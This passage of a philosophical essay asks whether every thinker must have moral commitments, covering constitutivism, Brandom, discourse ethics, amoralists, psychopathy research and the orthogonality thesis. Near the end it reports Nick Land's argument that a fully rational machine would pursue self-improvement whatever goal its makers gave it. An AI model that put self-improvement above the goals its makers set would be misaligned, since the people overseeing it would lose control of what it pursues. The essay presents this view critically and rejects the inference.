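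Later writers have tried to do without inescapability. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that both sides are wrong about where the norm's authority comes from. Paakkunainen holds in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems the best reply to Enoch. A woman can have reasons to look after her brother because she is his sister, without first needing a reason to have been born into the family.

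On Korsgaard's reading in *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Kant never doubted that the categorical imperative is a principle of practical reason. He asked how it could have authority over us because he wondered how pure reason could move anyone to act.

So Enoch's objection probably doesn't defeat constitutivism as a whole, though Ferrero allows that it does more damage to particular versions. The more morality a version builds into agency, the easier it is to find someone who doesn't qualify as an agent but can still argue. Ferrero's own defence requires only that agents weigh reasons and act on them, and he doesn't try to derive any moral norms from that. The thief weighed reasons for a fortnight, so he is an agent in this sense, and protesting wouldn't change that. But suppose Korsgaard adds that an agent must also treat other people's reasons as having force for him. Then the thief isn't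 fully an agent, yet unlike the parrot he can reply that he deliberates, chooses and corrects his mistakes, and ask why he should want the rest.

### How anyone manages to act badly

Immoral action again raises the puzzle of how anyone can break a constitutive norm, mainly for Korsgaard. Gewirth has little trouble with it, since on his view wrongdoers contradict themselves, and people often do that. Velleman never said that action had to be moral.

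She answers by comparing actions to houses. A house is meant to give shelter, so anyone who builds one is trying to keep the rain out. If the roof leaks, it is a bad house. We deny that it is a house at all only when the faults are extreme, as with a heap of bricks under a tarpaulin. Bad actions are likewise defective actions, and the person who does them has partly failed at what he was trying to do.

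This requires actions to meet the standard to a greater or lesser degree, and Garnett points out that step 3 of Korsgaard's derivation left no room for degrees, because you either act on some principle or are a heap. Korsgaard instead finds the degrees in how unified a person is. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), she had already argued that an action is good when a person chooses it in a way that unifies her. She thinks some principles unify a person better than others, and that moral principles do it best.

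Her example of a badly unified person is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He feels restless before he has read anything and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in, but before buying anything he meets his friend Neil and follows him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a drink and is unable to work.

Jeremy certainly wasted his evening, but Garnett finds no disunity in him. Jeremy always follows one principle, which is to do whatever he most wants at the time. A thoroughly virtuous student could have had the same evening if the book had been a present for his father and he had been in love with Neil. Korsgaard ranks the tyrant below Jeremy, even though the tyrant pursues power single-mindedly.

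Garnett suspects that "unity" changes meaning in Korsgaard's argument. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts would seem not to belong together. A house needs some kind of unity to be more than a pile of materials, but Gehry's mismatched design doesn't mean that his roof leaks. Similarly, an agent needs enough unity for his choices to be his own. Korsgaard has to show that morality provides this same unity, and her examples don't show that.

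The thief has the first kind of unity. He kept to one plan for two weeks and changed it when the facts changed, which Jeremy could not do. Korsgaard can say that his burglary is defective because he gives the owner's reasons no weight. But that claim depends on step 5, and the appeal to unity adds no support for it.

Treating wickedness as a lack of unity in the agent also has an uncomfortable implication. If a worse action is less fully the agent's own, then the worst people are the least responsible for what they do. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard's account does not deal adequately with evil. A torturer who plans his work carefully and takes pride in it seems to be fully the author of his actions, which is a large part of why we condemn him.

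### Agents and minds

If one of these derivations did succeed, it would tell us about agents, and the claim we started with was about minds. Ferrero's agents shape their conduct by what they take to be reasons, and can ask for reasons and give them. He accepts that human beings are not agents of this kind at every moment of their lives, and mentions two sorts of being that never are. One is the wanton, a creature of Frankfurt's that acts on its strongest desire without caring which desire that is. (Korsgaard puts the other animals on the far side of a similar line, though she thinks we have obligations to them.)

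The other is more of a problem for the claim about minds. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined weather-watchers, beings rooted to the ground that observe the sky, form beliefs about it and hope for sun, but can't act or even try to. A weather-watcher might notice that the wind has shifted, infer that rain is coming, and drop that inference when the clouds break up. It seems to think, but it has no purposes to act for, so Gewirth's first step doesn't apply to it, and it has no behaviour for Velleman's aim to guide.

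Korsgaard might reply that the watcher acts when it draws an inference, much as Peirce counted reasoning as a form of conduct. Then the early steps of her derivation could apply to it, since it has to accept or reject what it is inclined to believe, and needs principles to do so. Even the claim that reasons are public looks right here. If dark clouds are a reason for one watcher to expect rain, they are a reason for any other watcher who can see them. But two watchers can share all their evidence and agree about tomorrow's weather while one hopes for rain and the other for sun, and their agreement gives neither a reason to care what the other hopes for.

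## Whether reasoning with others brings moral obligations

The weather-watchers think without ever speaking to one another, and the thief worked out his plan alone. Some philosophers doubt that a creature could think alone like this unless it had first learnt to answer to others. They hold that having a mind is partly a status, like being a witness in court, that nobody can have alone. If they are right, the thief depended on other people long before he made his plan, and he may owe them something for it.

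### The space of reasons

The idea goes back to Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he describes John, who sells ties in a shop with electric light when such lighting is new. John calls a tie green. A friend takes him outside, where it is plainly blue, and reminds him that taking a tie outside doesn't change its colour. So John learns to say that the tie only looks green in the shop. Sellars thought that reporting a colour, rather than just making a noise in response to it, requires knowing something about when such reports are reliable. John learns this from people who correct him.

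In a passage of the same essay that McDowell calls important, Sellars says something similar about knowledge. When we say that a woman knows the pub shuts at eleven, we are placing her state in what he called the space of reasons, not describing it as a doctor might. Others can ask her to justify what she says, and she can do it, perhaps by mentioning the sign on the door. Many philosophers think this requirement is too strict, since most people know that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 but have no idea where they learnt it. Sellars could answer that they can still give a reason, if only that it's in all the books.

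Brandom built a theory of mind on reasoning with others. According to Brandom (2018), sapience depends on content that can both serve as a reason and need one. A parrot that squawks "fire" when it smells smoke may be as reliable as a smoke alarm, but it doesn't treat its squawk as a reason to leave the building, or the smoke as a reason for the squawk.

Brandom finds in Kant the idea that anyone who makes a judgment has to draw its consequences, have reasons for it, and give up whatever conflicts with it. The thief did all this by himself when the neighbour turned up. But Graves (2020) argues in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* that removing conflicting commitments, a task on which Brandom and Korsgaard both rely, isn't enough on its own. Brandom also thinks more is needed, and he looks for it in conversation.

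### A rat in the wall

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score on all the players. The score records what each has committed herself to and what she is entitled to claim. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Brandom's *Précis of A Spirit of Trust* (2020) gives the example of rodents and reptiles. No animal can be both. A person can say that one is, but she can't be entitled to both claims. If she calls an animal a reptile, she is committed to its having a backbone, even if she denies that it has one.

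Suppose Anna and Ben hear scratching behind the kitchen wall.

| What happens | Where Anna stands | Where Ben stands |
|---|---|---|
| Anna says there is a rat in the wall. | She is committed to a rat, and so to a rodent with a backbone. She is entitled to this until someone objects. | He may repeat her claim and send anyone who doubts it to her. |
| Ben says it is next door's gecko, which escaped this morning. | She is still committed, but now has to defend her claim. | He is committed to a reptile, which rules out a rodent, and has to defend that. |
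| Anna points out that something has gnawed the skirting board, and that geckos don't gnaw. | She has given a reason. If Ben accepts it, she is entitled to the rat again. | If he accepts her reason, he loses his entitlement to the gecko. |
| Ben agrees about the rat but says the gecko is still missing. | She keeps the rat, and may now tell others about the gecko on Ben's authority. | He has withdrawn one claim, taken over hers, and kept his claim about the escape. |

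No one keeps an official score. If Ben believes that geckos do gnaw, Anna has proved nothing by his score, and they will have to argue about geckos. What either of them means by "rat" depends on which moves in an argument the word allows and forbids, so Brandom thinks that someone who couldn't keep score at all wouldn't be saying anything.

When Ben objects, Anna owes him an answer, which is a small obligation to another person. But this obligation concerns only the rat, so she could meet it fully and still refuse to help him look for the gecko.

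### Why Anna needs Ben

Brandom thinks that Anna couldn't have committed herself to anything without someone like Ben. In *Recollection and Recognition* (2019), he explains this by contrasting Kant with Hegel. Kant, as Brandom reads him, thinks a rational being can make herself responsible simply by taking herself to be responsible, while Hegel thinks someone else also has to hold her responsible.

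A man resolves to give up smoking. On Saturday he has a cigarette and decides that weekends don't count. On Monday he has another and decides that he only meant to give up whole packets. If his own say-so settles what he committed himself to, he can't break his resolution, so he never really made one. Hegel's Master has the same problem, because he wants authority without responsibility to anyone, and so nothing he does could count as getting it wrong.

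Not just anyone's objection counts, though. If the smoker thinks his brother has no business commenting, his brother's complaints mean nothing to him. He has to grant somebody the authority to hold him to his word, and that person has to grant him the authority to give it. Brandom calls this mutual recognition.

The woman who wrote 44 for 36 plus 18 is an awkward case for Brandom, since she caught her own mistake while alone. He could say that she learnt to add among people who would have caught it too. That seems plausible, but then she only needs other people to have recognised her in the past, and could now live alone and still do sums.

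Brandom's model requires mutual recognition with some other person, and he says that two people are enough to form such a community. Kant held that everybody has a duty to respect the authority of every rational being, and he treated this duty as a basic fact about rational beings, not something their attitudes create. Hegel, as Brandom reads him, wants to explain that authority, so he makes other people's respect one of its ingredients. This explains more than Kant did, but it doesn't establish a duty to respect every rational being, because authority that depends on respect from some people need not depend on respect from all.

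Brandom acknowledges that Hegel begins with the norms for using concepts and reaches moral norms much later. At the end of Hegel's story, people confess that they have fallen short of their norms and trust one another to forgive them. Brandom reads Hegel as holding that talk implicitly committed people to this forgiveness all along. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek says he finds this hopelessly utopian.

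To forgive someone in this sense is to go back over their errors and find a norm they were getting closer to, as a judge may find a sensible rule in a confused set of old decisions. We probably couldn't learn from one another without doing some of this. But Anna can interpret Ben's reasons for suspecting the gecko charitably and still never forgive him for denting her car.

### What arguing presupposes

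Two German philosophers, Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, looked for the basis of morality in the act of arguing. Apel made the case in the early 1970s, and Habermas developed it in a 1983 essay on what he called discourse ethics. Both rely on the idea of a performative contradiction, in which a speaker's act of saying something conflicts with what she says. A standard example is "I do not exist", which could have been true but which nobody can truthfully assert.

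Suppose a village meets to decide whether a landowner may close a footpath. He argues that closing it is justified and that the people who walk there should keep quiet. Calling the closure justified implies that it can survive objections, but he wants to silence the people most likely to raise them. If he also argues that nobody owes anyone a hearing, he is still asking the others to hear that argument.

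Habermas lists several rules that he thinks every arguer presupposes, drawing on the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Speakers must mean what they say. Anyone able to speak may join in, question any claim and make any claim, and nobody may use force to stop them. He supports the rule about sincerity by pointing out that it makes no sense to say you convinced someone by lying to her. You only talked her into it. (The contrast is clearer in German. In English, a con man convinces people for a living.)

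Apel thought these rules already contained the core of an ethics, because anyone who argues has accepted everyone else as an equal partner. Habermas combined the rules with an account of what it is to justify a norm, and concluded that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it. On this view, the walkers would have to be able to freely accept the consequences of the landowner's closure.

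### Leaving the argument

A slave owner in the 1840s could have debated theology with a man he owned, answered every point fairly, conceded two of them, and then sent him back to the fields. He would have followed every rule of argument during the debate. If those rules bind people only as arguers, they don't apply to what he did afterwards.

Habermas himself made this objection to Apel. He didn't think it obvious that rules we can't avoid when we argue also govern what we do the rest of the time, which is partly why his own argument is longer.

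Apel replied that no one can decide whether to accept the rules from outside argument. Anyone who wonders whether to accept them is already weighing reasons, and thinking alone is a kind of argument with imagined opponents. This resembles Ferrero's defence of agency and has much the same limit. If Apel is right, the slave owner can't argue his way out of the rules, but he wasn't trying to, because he had stopped arguing.

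According to Habermas, someone who refuses to argue still grew up, and goes on living, among people who make claims on one another and expect reasons for them. He could escape only by withdrawing from everyone, which Habermas thought would end in suicide or serious mental illness. Nor can he rely on lies. A thief who says he has come to read the meter can fool a neighbour only because most people who say so are telling the truth.

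It seems true that a lying thief depends on other people's honesty, and that he must be honest with somebody to stay sane. But a counterfeiter also depends on genuine money and still makes a living, and the thief can be honest with his friends while lying to householders. Habermas later wrote that the "must" in his presuppositions wasn't a moral "must", which makes his position easier to defend but less useful as an argument against the thief.

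Albrecht Wellmer, a former assistant of Habermas's, identified what is probably the underlying problem. Duties of argument concern arguments, whoever makes them, while moral duties concern people. The slave therefore has a claim to his freedom however badly he argues about theology.

The thief has never said that his burglary was justified. If he did say so to the owner, discourse ethics would still require him to produce a norm that she could accept, and it's hard to think of one.

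### Teaching an automaton to talk

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani presents the most ambitious version of the social view of mind in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He defines a mind by what it does, so something made of any material could have one if it did the right things. To find out what those things are, he imagines building a mind. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) follows this thought experiment step by step.

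It begins with an automaton that has senses and a few built-in preferences. The automaton watches a fuzzy grey thing come out from behind a bush, approach a black slab and make a noise. This is the scene of the monkey at the monolith from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The automaton can tell roughly where things are and the order of events, but it has no concept of a monkey or of itself.

Negarestani then names it Kanzi, equips it to make sounds, and puts it with two automata called Sue and Matata, who can already talk. (The names come from a well-known study of language in bonobos.) They give Kanzi labels for what it senses, and they contradict it. Kanzi learns that there are other views of the same scene, so things may not be as they seem to it. Later it learns which claims follow from which. If it calls something red, it may call it coloured but not green. If it accepts Sue's claim that the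 red has blue mixed into it, the thing is purple and other consequences follow.

Negarestani thinks we need not fear a malevolent artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities). He argues that if it really used concepts, its ideals would be "susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason", and it could revise them in discussion with others, including us.

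But Kanzi, Sue and Matata talk about the monkey and never with it. They could correct one another for years, become very good at predicting where monkeys go, and use that knowledge to trap them. An ideal that is open to correction may still never change if nobody in the conversation objects to it. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Negarestani doesn't engage with the arguments about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. It says he ends with an idea taken from Plato's later dialogues, that understanding intelligence and bringing it about is our vocation and the nearest we can come to the Good. That is an ethics in the broad sense, but it doesn't include the monkey.

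### From "something must matter" to everyone's freedom

Peter Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, also draws heavily on Brandom, but he tries to derive a duty to everyone. In a short online piece with the same title as his 2025 book, *The Revenge of Reason*, Wolfendale (2026) says the important thing about reason is that it can revise anything, including its own rules, not that it builds on secure foundations. He sees autonomy as the practical side of the same capacity. An autonomous being can question any of its desires, projects and principles, and ask who it wants to be.

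His example is Jonathan Gorard, a mathematical physicist who was used to being the cleverest person in the room. One day he struggled with a problem that a fellow student solved at once. He realised that he wasn't who he had thought he was, and that he no longer had to do pure mathematics just because people expected it of him, but could work on the applied problems he liked.

In *Artificial reason*, a review of Wolfendale's book, Newson (2026) writes that Wolfendale thinks the game of giving and asking for reasons could run on any material, not just a brain, and that a machine able to play it fully would be as autonomous as any human. Wolfendale calls himself a computationalist at heart, though he thinks calling the mind software and the brain hardware is a bad metaphor.

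He doesn't think current AI systems are, because their designers set their goals, so they can solve problems but can't choose which problems to solve. In his essay for Aeon, he says that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, would never think of flipping the board or bribing a judge. He also complains that language models don't reliably keep track of whether what they say is true or consistent, and don't go on learning after training as people do. Those complaints are about how engineers build the systems now, and may soon be out of date. The point about goals would still apply to much better systems, because a system could become far better at solving problems without ever asking why it should solve them.

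Animals lack the same thing, on his account. He sees them as bundles of drives that evolution has pointed towards survival and reproduction, and thinks that they can plan but can't ask whether to want what they want. (Newson thinks he draws this line much too sharply.)

Wolfendale makes the step to ethics in his essay "Why Does Anything Matter?", which Newson quotes. He argues that if a free being can revise every aim, no particular aim is compulsory, but that a being to whom nothing mattered couldn't choose at all. He concludes that "the only thing that matters necessarily" is "that something must matter". From this he infers that, whoever we are and whatever we want, "we should care about the freedom of ourselves and others".

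The thief can accept the first part of the argument, that something must matter to him if he is to choose, because money matters to him. It may even follow that he should value his own freedom, since he needs it to go on deciding what matters. But he can meet the requirement that something matter to him without caring what matters to the owner.

Wolfendale connects the two by saying that our capacity to understand and change ourselves depends to some extent on our capacity to do it together. In the Aeon essay, he writes that freedom is best preserved "by gifting it to others". This has some merit, since Gorard could not have learnt what he did without the other student. But the thief could get the same help from a few frank friends.

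If we did grant the duty, it would condemn the burglary for a specific reason. Wolfendale criticises liberals for thinking that freedom is just a lack of interference. He argues that choosing takes attention, and that many trivial choices can crowd out the important ones. The owner will spend the next month thinking about locks, insurance forms and whether to leave a light on, so the thief will have taken attention she could have given to more important choices, as well as her jewellery.

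### Land's opposite conclusion

Nick Land, a British philosopher who influenced Negarestani's early work, thinks both men mistake human intelligence for intelligence in general. His example is bitcoin. The network keeps a shared record of every payment, and its software rejects any attempt to spend the same coin twice, without anyone having to persuade anyone else. Land concludes that bitcoin is a form of intelligence that distinguishes real from fake without giving or asking for reasons, and does so better than fallible people can. Le thinks Land's argument answers Negarestani.

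This is hard to agree with, since a vending machine also rejects fake coins without discussion. And in August 2010, the Bitcoin network accepted about 184 billion coins that someone had created through a bug, although the system should never contain more than 21 million. The developers wrote a fix, and users switched to a version of the record without those coins, because people could see that something had gone wrong and explain it to one another.

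Land has a better argument about goals. A being needs intelligence to get whatever it wants, so anyone who pursues a goal is also pursuing intelligence. Land infers that intelligence is what we really want, and that our particular goals are ways of getting more of it. He thinks a machine that fully understood this would put everything into improving itself, whatever goal its makers had given it. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But self-improvement, the goal he thinks intelligence leads to, has nothing to do with treating anyone well.

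This doesn't follow either, because an activity can require something without aiming at it. Every drive uses fuel, but people don't drive in order to burn it. Every burglary requires some knowledge of locks, but a thief who kept studying locks for that reason would never commit one.

Land's argument closely resembles Wolfendale's. Each identifies something that a being needs whatever its goals are, freedom for Wolfendale and intelligence for Land, and concludes that every such being ought to promote it for its own sake. Yet they reach opposite views of what a perfectly rational being would care about. If the inference fails for intelligence, we can't rely on it for freedom.

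### Thieves who keep perfect score

Suppose that the thief joins a gang of four, and that they reason together impeccably. When the lookout says that the street is clear, the others hold him accountable for the claim. When the driver doubts the plan, the others answer her, and the youngest member may object to anything. They never lie to one another and they divide the takings equally, because, as Socrates remarks in Plato's *Republic*, a band of robbers who wronged one another would never get anything done. But they extend none of this to anybody else.

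The gang meet Brandom's conditions. Each member has three people who hold him to his word, and he accepts their right to do so. The owner also holds the gang responsible for the window and the jewellery, but they don't acknowledge that responsibility, and Brandom keeps Kant's principle that people are responsible only for what they acknowledge. But Brandom notes that Kant allowed for people to acknowledge something implicitly, just by thinking and talking, so the gang may acknowledge more than they realise.

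Burglars have to treat people outside their gang as reasoners to some extent. Suppose a neighbour mentions that the owner will be back on Thursday, and the gang moves the job to Wednesday. By taking her word for it, they treat her as someone who makes claims and can be entitled to them. To fool her with a story about the meter, they also have to work out what she would infer from it. They share a language with her too. Thompson argues in *Normative Binding* that anyone who makes judgments about objects thereby comes under communal norms of meaning, and the gang needs to mean the same by "Thursday" as she does. So they can't reason well among other reasoners while keeping track only of what their friends are committed and entitled to claim.

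But you can keep score on someone without letting her keep score on you. For example, codebreakers who read an enemy's messages treat him as well informed and mostly consistent, and they use what they learn to sink his ships.

The gang do owe outsiders' reasons some attention. If the owner came home early and shouted that they were drilling into the boiler instead of the safe, they would be foolish to ignore her because of who she was. A good objection is good whoever makes it, and in this sense every reasoner has a claim to a hearing. Wellmer's distinction matters here because ignoring her would be a mistake about the boiler, which they could correct by moving to the safe.

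The gang can say that they answer to the lookout and not the owner because they work with the lookout. Since the owner reasons just as well, this may seem arbitrary, and it is a poor moral justification, but it is enough for the kind of recognition Brandom describes. Two chess players have to answer to each other for their moves, but they owe no explanation to equally good players at the next table. These arguments therefore show only that we owe recognition to the people we deal with, although attention to good reasons extends to everyone. Extending recognition to everyone as well would require Kant's duty to respect every rational being, which Kant took as his starting point.

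If the owner asks the gang why they chose her house, the thief may try to justify himself, and Habermas's argument that reasoning with others brings moral obligations would then apply to him. He may also avoid the argument by leaving without answering.

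## Whether a thinker can lack moral commitment

A burglar who walks out of an argument about his crime may still have moral commitments, because he may be leaving to avoid what he knows he would have to admit. So he isn't a clear counterexample to the claim that every thinker has moral commitments. A clear counterexample would be a thinker that is committed to norms of reasoning but never thinks it has made a mistake merely because it has wronged somebody. Philosophers have been describing such thinkers since at least the 1790s.

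### A state of devils

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that even a race of devils could found a working state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that will protect him but secretly wants to exempt himself. Kant thought a good constitution could set these selfish wishes against one another, so that the devils behaved in public as if they had no bad intentions. For example, a devil who wants to cheat on his taxes pays them because a second devil earns a bonus for catching him, and a third earns one for catching the second taking bribes.

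The devils in the story must be able to predict one another and must prefer lasting safety to a quick gain, but they need not respect the law or each other. They would still have been thinking when they drew up their constitution, even if it was a bad one and the state didn't last. We might doubt that it would, since sooner or later some devil will hold an office that nobody can check.

Someone who believes that every thinker has moral commitments could reply that Kant credits the devils only with understanding, his name for the capacity to use concepts. In his ethics, the moral law comes from reason, a different capacity. On this reading, the devils lack part of a full mind and, like crocodiles, are not evil.

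But Kant made a larger concession in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he says that the most rational being in the world might reason superbly about how to satisfy its inclinations without ever suspecting that a moral law exists. Kant was sure that the moral law binds us, but he didn't think, at least in that footnote, that anyone could derive this from the mere fact that we reason.

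### The amoralist

Unlike the devils, who may have no moral concepts at all, the amoralist whom the American philosopher David Brink described in the 1980s uses them fluently. She agrees that it would be wrong to cheat her aunt out of a legacy and can explain why, but this gives her no motive to refrain. Brink used this example to argue against the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive to avoid it.

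The example counts against that view only if her judgement is genuine, and the usual reply is that it isn't. R. M. Hare suggested that people like her use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what others call wrong. According to Sackris in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Michael Smith thinks that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements, or don't make them as other people do. Smith compares the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who reliably calls tomatoes red because she wears a device that tells her the colours of things. We may doubt that she has mastered the word "red".

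This reply may save the view Brink was attacking, but it doesn't support the claim that ethics is part of having a mind. If the amoralist really judges that cheating is wrong, she is a thinker who isn't committed to a norm she can state. If she doesn't, she makes no moral judgements, but she can still think, just as the blind woman can.

The amoralist might be committed to morality but unmoved by it. A woman with severe depression may know that she ought to visit her brother in hospital and still be unable to get out of bed. Smith allows for such cases and counts them as failures of practical rationality. But the depressed woman reproaches herself, so she sees her failure as something to put right. The amoralist doesn't reproach herself and isn't suppressing anything. To claim that she is, we would need some sign of it in what she says or does.

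### Caligula without contradictions

Allan Gibbard posed a problem for Korsgaard by imagining a Caligula who goes further than the amoralist. He wants above all to make other people suffer, and his values and beliefs are perfectly coherent. Sharon Street, who wrote her doctorate under Korsgaard, accepts that such a person is possible and says that he would have good reason to torture people.

Street is a constructivist about reasons. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) describes the core of this view as the idea that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. Korsgaard is also a constructivist, but she thinks that anyone who values anything is thereby committed to morality. Street thinks that valuing by itself has no moral content, so what agents have reason to do depends on what they happen to value.

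Perfect coherence is harder to achieve than it sounds. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. Yet when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, takes up her point that a man whose preferences change at midnight is in conflict with himself. For example, on Monday he books an operation without an anaesthetic for the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets the choice.

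To be coherent, Caligula must have no attachments that might give him reasons to stop tormenting people. He can't love anybody whose suffering he would mind, or want his victims to admire him. The historical Caligula doesn't fit this description, because he had his dead sister Drusilla declared a goddess and liked being worshipped. If the coherent Caligula's own guards try to kill him, he can run away, but he can't believe that they are wronging him unless he can explain why he didn't wrong his victims.

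Caligula is a problem for the objection that anyone who fully understood suffering would want to prevent it, because he has to understand suffering quite well to be good at causing it. Perhaps no human being could understand it that well and remain unmoved. Street herself thinks that characters like this turn out to be very unlike us once we fill in the details. But the claim about minds is supposed to hold for every thinker, so a fact about human beings alone would not support it.

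A fairer objection is that a story can hide a contradiction. You can follow a story about a woman who discovers the largest prime number, although there is no such number. A short proof exposes the contradiction in that story. Korsgaard and Gewirth tried to show a contradiction in the idea of a mind without moral commitments, but their derivations have gaps at the steps that should produce it. So we have no good reason to think Caligula is impossible, though we haven't proved that he is possible.

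### Reasons to stop

Street's verdict that Caligula has reason to torture people sounds monstrous, and many philosophers reject it. They disagree about what reasons are.

Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons", an essay from around 1980, that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from what you already care about. Wanting to do something isn't always enough to give you a reason to do it. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. He thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he doesn't, because he wants gin. Caligula has made no such mistake. If sound deliberation from what he cares about couldn't lead him to mercy, then on Williams's view he has no reason to be merciful.

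Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him selfish and brutal, but Williams thought we couldn't truthfully say he has a reason to be nicer if nothing in his motives supports it. T. M. Scanlon replied that anyone who calls the husband brutal is already accusing him of failing to see what he is doing to her as a reason to treat her better. Scanlon and Parfit think that, whatever he wants, her suffering gives him a reason to stop, which he fails to see.

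Scanlon seems right that words like "brutal" criticise what the husband pays attention to. But Williams could agree that this is a terrible defect in the husband while denying that it is a defect in his reasoning. Manne (2011), in *Not by Reasons Alone*, sides with Williams about reasons and argues that practical reason is not a suitable master concept for ethics. If she is right, we lose little by giving up the claim that the husband has a reason to stop, because we can condemn him in many other ways.

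We needn't decide between Williams and Scanlon to answer the question about minds. If Williams is right, the husband may be reasoning perfectly. If Scanlon is right, the husband misses a reason, but so does someone who sees nothing in string quartets, and missing one kind of reason doesn't stop a person responding to others. Scanlon avoids calling such people irrational because he keeps that word for those who fail to follow their own judgements about what they have reason to do, and the husband follows his.

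Parfit is harsher, and thinks that some preferences are irrational in themselves, including indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. But a man with this preference still has to be able to think, because to act on it he must look at a calendar, compare dates and ring the hospital.

On Davidson's view of interpretation, we couldn't credit a mind with any beliefs if it recognized no reasons of any kind. Caligula is far from that case, since he notices when his evidence is poor or his plans conflict.

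### What psychopaths know

Some real people may be a little like the amoralist. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopathic patients who were charming and often clever, but showed no remorse. He compared them to colour-blind people. He thought they could repeat what others said about good and evil, but that the words meant nothing to them.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this idea with a task first used on children. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, children as young as three think a teacher's permission makes it fine to talk in class but not to hit someone. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional wrong and hitting a moral one. Blair told stories about both kinds of act to ten psychopaths and ten other men in British high-security hospitals.

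The psychopaths tended to say that nothing was fine with permission, not even talking in class. If they couldn't see what was special about moral wrongs, we might have expected them to say that hitting was fine with permission too. They also mentioned harm to victims less often when they explained their answers. Blair concluded that they failed to draw the distinction. But, as Blair recognised, men who hoped to be released had an obvious motive to disapprove of everything. The sample was also very small, with only ten psychopaths.

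In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed the incentive for prisoners to try to look good by disapproving of everything. They asked 109 prisoners, with psychopathy scores from low to high, to sort a list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs, and told them that half the acts were moral wrongs. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how accurately he sorted them, although some components of the score did.

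This is good evidence against moral colour-blindness. It is weaker evidence about commitment, because the prisoners could succeed by knowing how other people classify the acts. In the same way, an atheist who went to a Catholic school can often tell a mortal sin from a venial one.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies totaling 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife, and scored them on how far they relied on general principles rather than self-interest. In a separate analysis of 4,294 participants, the researchers examined how much weight people give to different moral concerns. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with psychopathy, on a scale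 where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Unusual answers, both kinds of test together | .14 |
| Unusual answers to dilemmas about killing one to save several | .16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | .10 (could be chance) |
| Weight given to harm | −.26 |
| Weight given to fairness | −.17 |
| Weight given to loyalty | −.07 (could be chance) |

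A correlation of .14 is tiny, since it means that psychopathy accounts for only about 2 per cent of the differences between people's answers (.14 squared). Even .14 may be too high, because the average was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones. The scoring of the dilemmas is also odd, because researchers counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of abnormal judgement. A conscientious utilitarian would therefore have been scored in the same way as a psychopath who gave that answer.

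The figure for harm is larger, at about 7 per cent of the differences. It concerns what people care about rather than what they know. Marshall and colleagues point out that it wasn't significantly larger than the figures for other concerns. Still, it fits one explanation they consider, that psychopathic people understand morality but don't care about it.

Other studies partly support this explanation. Sackris describes a 1997 experiment in which Blair and others measured men's skin responses to pictures. Psychopathic men reacted less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to a snake or a shark's open mouth. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that French students with more psychopathic traits differed from other students in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable.

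The line between knowing and caring isn't always this clear. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, discusses a study that asked some American online workers what they found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. Psychopathy seemed to affect both sets of answers. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated physical harm from emotional distress, which standard dilemmas don't do, and found that psychopathy affected some judgements.

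Brain scans haven't settled the matter. According to Sackris, a 2022 analysis of 25 imaging studies found no reduced activity in the amygdala, a region Blair had linked to psychopathy. An earlier analysis, which included 16 of the same publications, had found reduced activity there.

None of this is evidence of a real Caligula. Most of the people in these studies were students or members of the public who had filled in a questionnaire, and few would have met the criteria for a diagnosis. People who do meet them are often impulsive, so they aren't model reasoners. Correlations of this size also can't show that anyone has no moral commitments at all. But the evidence does make it hard to believe that people need a normal amount of moral concern to understand moral rules. If concern can fall a long way without a loss of understanding, anyone who says that thinking would stop when concern reached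 zero needs to explain why.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Debates about artificial intelligence have produced a more general argument, which doesn't rely on human psychology. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. Land rejects the thesis.

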